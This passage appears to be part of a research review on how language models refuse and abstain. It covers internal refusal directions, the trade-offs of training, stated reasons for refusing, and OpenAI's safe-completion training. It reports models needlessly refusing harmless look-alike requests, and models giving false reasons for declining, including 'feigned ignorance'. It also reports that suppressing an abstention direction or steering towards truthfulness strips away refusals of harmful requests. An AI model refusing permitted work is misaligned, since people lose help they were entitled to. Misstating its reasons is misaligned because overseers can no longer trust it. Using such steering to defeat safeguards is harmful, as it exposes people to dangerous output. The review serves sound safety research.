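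Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of declined request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet steering with any of them had almost the same effect on how often the model declined. The test set was built so that the unsteered model declined half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, and every direction raised both figures above 90%. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced, with some leading to moral objections and others to expressions of confusion.

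The overlap was partial. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

Harmful requests and unanswerable questions usually differ in topic and style, which can make their directions look more distinct than they are. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 213 sets of four similar prompts. For example, a question about how to find a phone number might name a fictional target, a real but sensitive one, or one the model can properly help with. In six models, the abstention and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they matched best.

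A probe trained on the safety prompts also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to decline forms first, and the reason for declining forms in the model's last layers. But they kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so their results may not hold for borderline cases.

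Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) also used matched prompts in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They derived separate directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, and found that steering the model with one direction changed how often it declined the other kinds of prompt.

This overlap can affect safety. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* derived an abstention direction entirely from harmless questions. The direction was only partly aligned with the refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.25 to 0.68), but suppressing it made three models respond to 72% to 100% of the harmful requests in a test set, almost all of which they had refused before. An automatic judge classed 36% to 94% of the responses as harmful. Removing the part of the direction that overlapped with refusal weakened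 the effect in two of the models but didn't eliminate it.

These results show that abstention and refusal are not independent under steering, but they don't show that a model's ordinary doubt about a fact affects its judgement of harm. Steering a feature strongly can change behaviour in ways that the feature doesn't at its normal strength, as Che and Li found with familiarity features.

### Does training against one error change the other?

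Son and colleagues tested this with actual training. They taught three models either to decline questions beyond their knowledge or to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones. They then measured answers to TriviaQA and responses to XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. (A harmless look-alike might ask how to kill a computer process.)

| Model and added training | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
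|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 63% | 20% | 17% | 100% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, knowledge | 52% | 9% | 40% | 97% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety | 49% | 19% | 32% | 100% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 45% | 30% | 25% | 99% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 44% | 11% | 45% | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 39% | 21% | 40% | 99% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 68% | 20% | 12% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B, knowledge | 53% | 9% | 37% | 100% | 69% |
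| Gemma 2 9B, safety | 45% | 13% | 42% | 94% | 80% |

Knowledge training cut wrong answers by more than half in all three models, with little or no loss in refusals of unsafe requests. But Llama and Qwen also began refusing many more harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Gemma, which already refused most of these before the training, refused somewhat fewer afterward.

Safety training made every model decline more trivia questions, even though the questions were harmless. In Llama, almost all the extra abstentions replaced right answers. Its wrong answers per question asked barely changed, but the share of its failures that were wrong answers rather than abstentions fell from 54% to 37%, because the extra abstentions counted as failures. Anyone who looked only at that share would think safety training had made Llama better at recognising what it didn't know.

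Some of these changes may reflect general damage from training. Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 66% to 42% after knowledge training and to 50% after safety training. The order of training also mattered. When knowledge training came before safety training, Llama refused 15% of the harmless look-alikes and got 57% of the trivia questions right. With the order reversed, it refused 75% and got 42% right.

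Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues found that making a model more truthful can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests (*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, 2025). They trained a small add-on to make Llama 3 8B give false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, then applied it in reverse. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA questions held back from training and on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions.

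| Strength of steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Mild steering changed little, while the settings that clearly improved accuracy also greatly weakened refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this trade-off to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals.

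Their own results allow another explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on commonsense questions raised unsafe responses from 0.8% to 9.2% but barely changed the TruthfulQA score (34.8% before, 34.6% after), so refusals can weaken without any gain in truthfulness. When the researchers protected refusal-related features during the same kind of training, unsafe responses stayed at 0.6% and the TruthfulQA score rose slightly, to 36.5%, so the trade-off is avoidable, at least in this model.

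The two studies need not conflict. Son and colleagues reduced errors by teaching models to decline, which could plausibly carry over to refusing harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues changed which answers the model preferred, without teaching it to decline anything. But the two studies' safety figures are hard to compare. Son and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B refused only 21% of AdvBench requests, while Mahmoud and colleagues found unsafe responses to fewer than 1%. A response can be safe without being a refusal, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

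A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at judging harm. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones ($r = -0.03$). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests and still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

Models may refuse harmless requests partly because of how their training examples are worded. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the refusals in safety-training data into the statement of refusal and the explanation for it, and found that the statement contributes to needless refusals. Explanations that mentioned details of the request affected how well models distinguished harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

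### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave when they didn't comply with requests in several categories of harm. About 70% of the replies cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of ability. The classification didn't test whether the reasons models gave influenced whether they complied.

A refusal can also be presented as ignorance. *Refusal Steering* (2025) calls this "feigned ignorance" and gives the example of a model output that says it can't recall what evolution is. Counting such replies as abstentions overestimates how often a model declines for lack of knowledge.

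Steering experiments show that a model can give a false reason for declining. *Abstention is not Refusal* used a question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards abstention, it said there was no record of such a person. When they steered Gemma 3 12B towards refusal, it said that answering would involve sexually suggestive content. Steering caused both replies, so neither stated reason was the real one. As with Cox and colleagues' steered answers, these replies don't show how often this happens in normal use.

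Reasoning models allow a more direct test, because researchers can hold the written reasoning fixed. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) did this with four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* They found that fixing a model's reasoning made whether it refused vary much less, so the reasoning does affect the outcome. But in models trained on another model's output, small differences in the opening sentence could completely determine whether the model refused. In those cases, reasons that appeared later in the text can't have decided the outcome.

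Few studies have directly tested whether a model's stated reason for refusing a request is what caused the refusal. A good test would change only the feature of the request named in that reason and check whether the model still refuses, much as hint studies do for ordinary answers.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training usually teaches a model to judge a request and then either comply or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the alternative OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI developed it in response to a weakness in its earlier model o3, which could answer a technical question in full but refuse to give the same information when the wording suggested worse intentions.

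Safe-completion training judges the content of the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In reinforcement learning, each response then earns

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both from 0 to 1. With invented scores, detailed dangerous instructions ($h = 1$, $s = 0$) earn 0, a bare refusal ($h = 0.1$, $s = 1$) earns 0.1, and a safe overview ($h = 0.6$, $s = 1$) earns 0.6. Declining has no fixed reward, unlike in the abstention schemes, so a refusal earns more if it explains the problem or suggests something useful.

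Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, which could have legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. When responses to malicious requests were safe, the safe-completion model's scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gave a bare refusal the lowest score.

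Human reviewers, who had neither that scale nor OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 also scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, although the two models differed in many other ways. Its remaining failures were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's.

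*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives and proposes a method that keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

### Dangers that a model confidently misses

The evidence on confident factual errors suggests that training a model to say "I don't know" mostly removes errors it makes with low confidence. By the same reasoning, a model that relies on its own judgment of whether a request is harmful will fail to refuse harmful requests that it confidently takes to be harmless. Making the model more cautious would catch more of the doubtful cases, but it would also lead the model to refuse more harmless requests and would leave many of the confident mistakes.

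This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how confident a model was that a request was harmless. Airavata refused many requests needlessly and also gave many harmful answers. That is consistent with the inference, but it could also have happened because the model's judgements were poor at every level of confidence.

Safe completions don't remove the problem. Separate reward models score the responses during training, but once people are using the model, it has to judge which details are dangerous. If it is confident that a dangerous detail is safe, it will include it. GPT-5's failures were less severe, which suggests that the method can still reduce the harm from such mistakes. A separate check on the answer could catch some of these mistakes, if it doesn't misjudge the same details.

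To test the inference, researchers could record a model's confidence that each request is harmless before it responds, then count the harmful answers at each level of confidence. For each level, they would need to report both the percentage of requests that got harmful answers and the level's share of all harmful answers.
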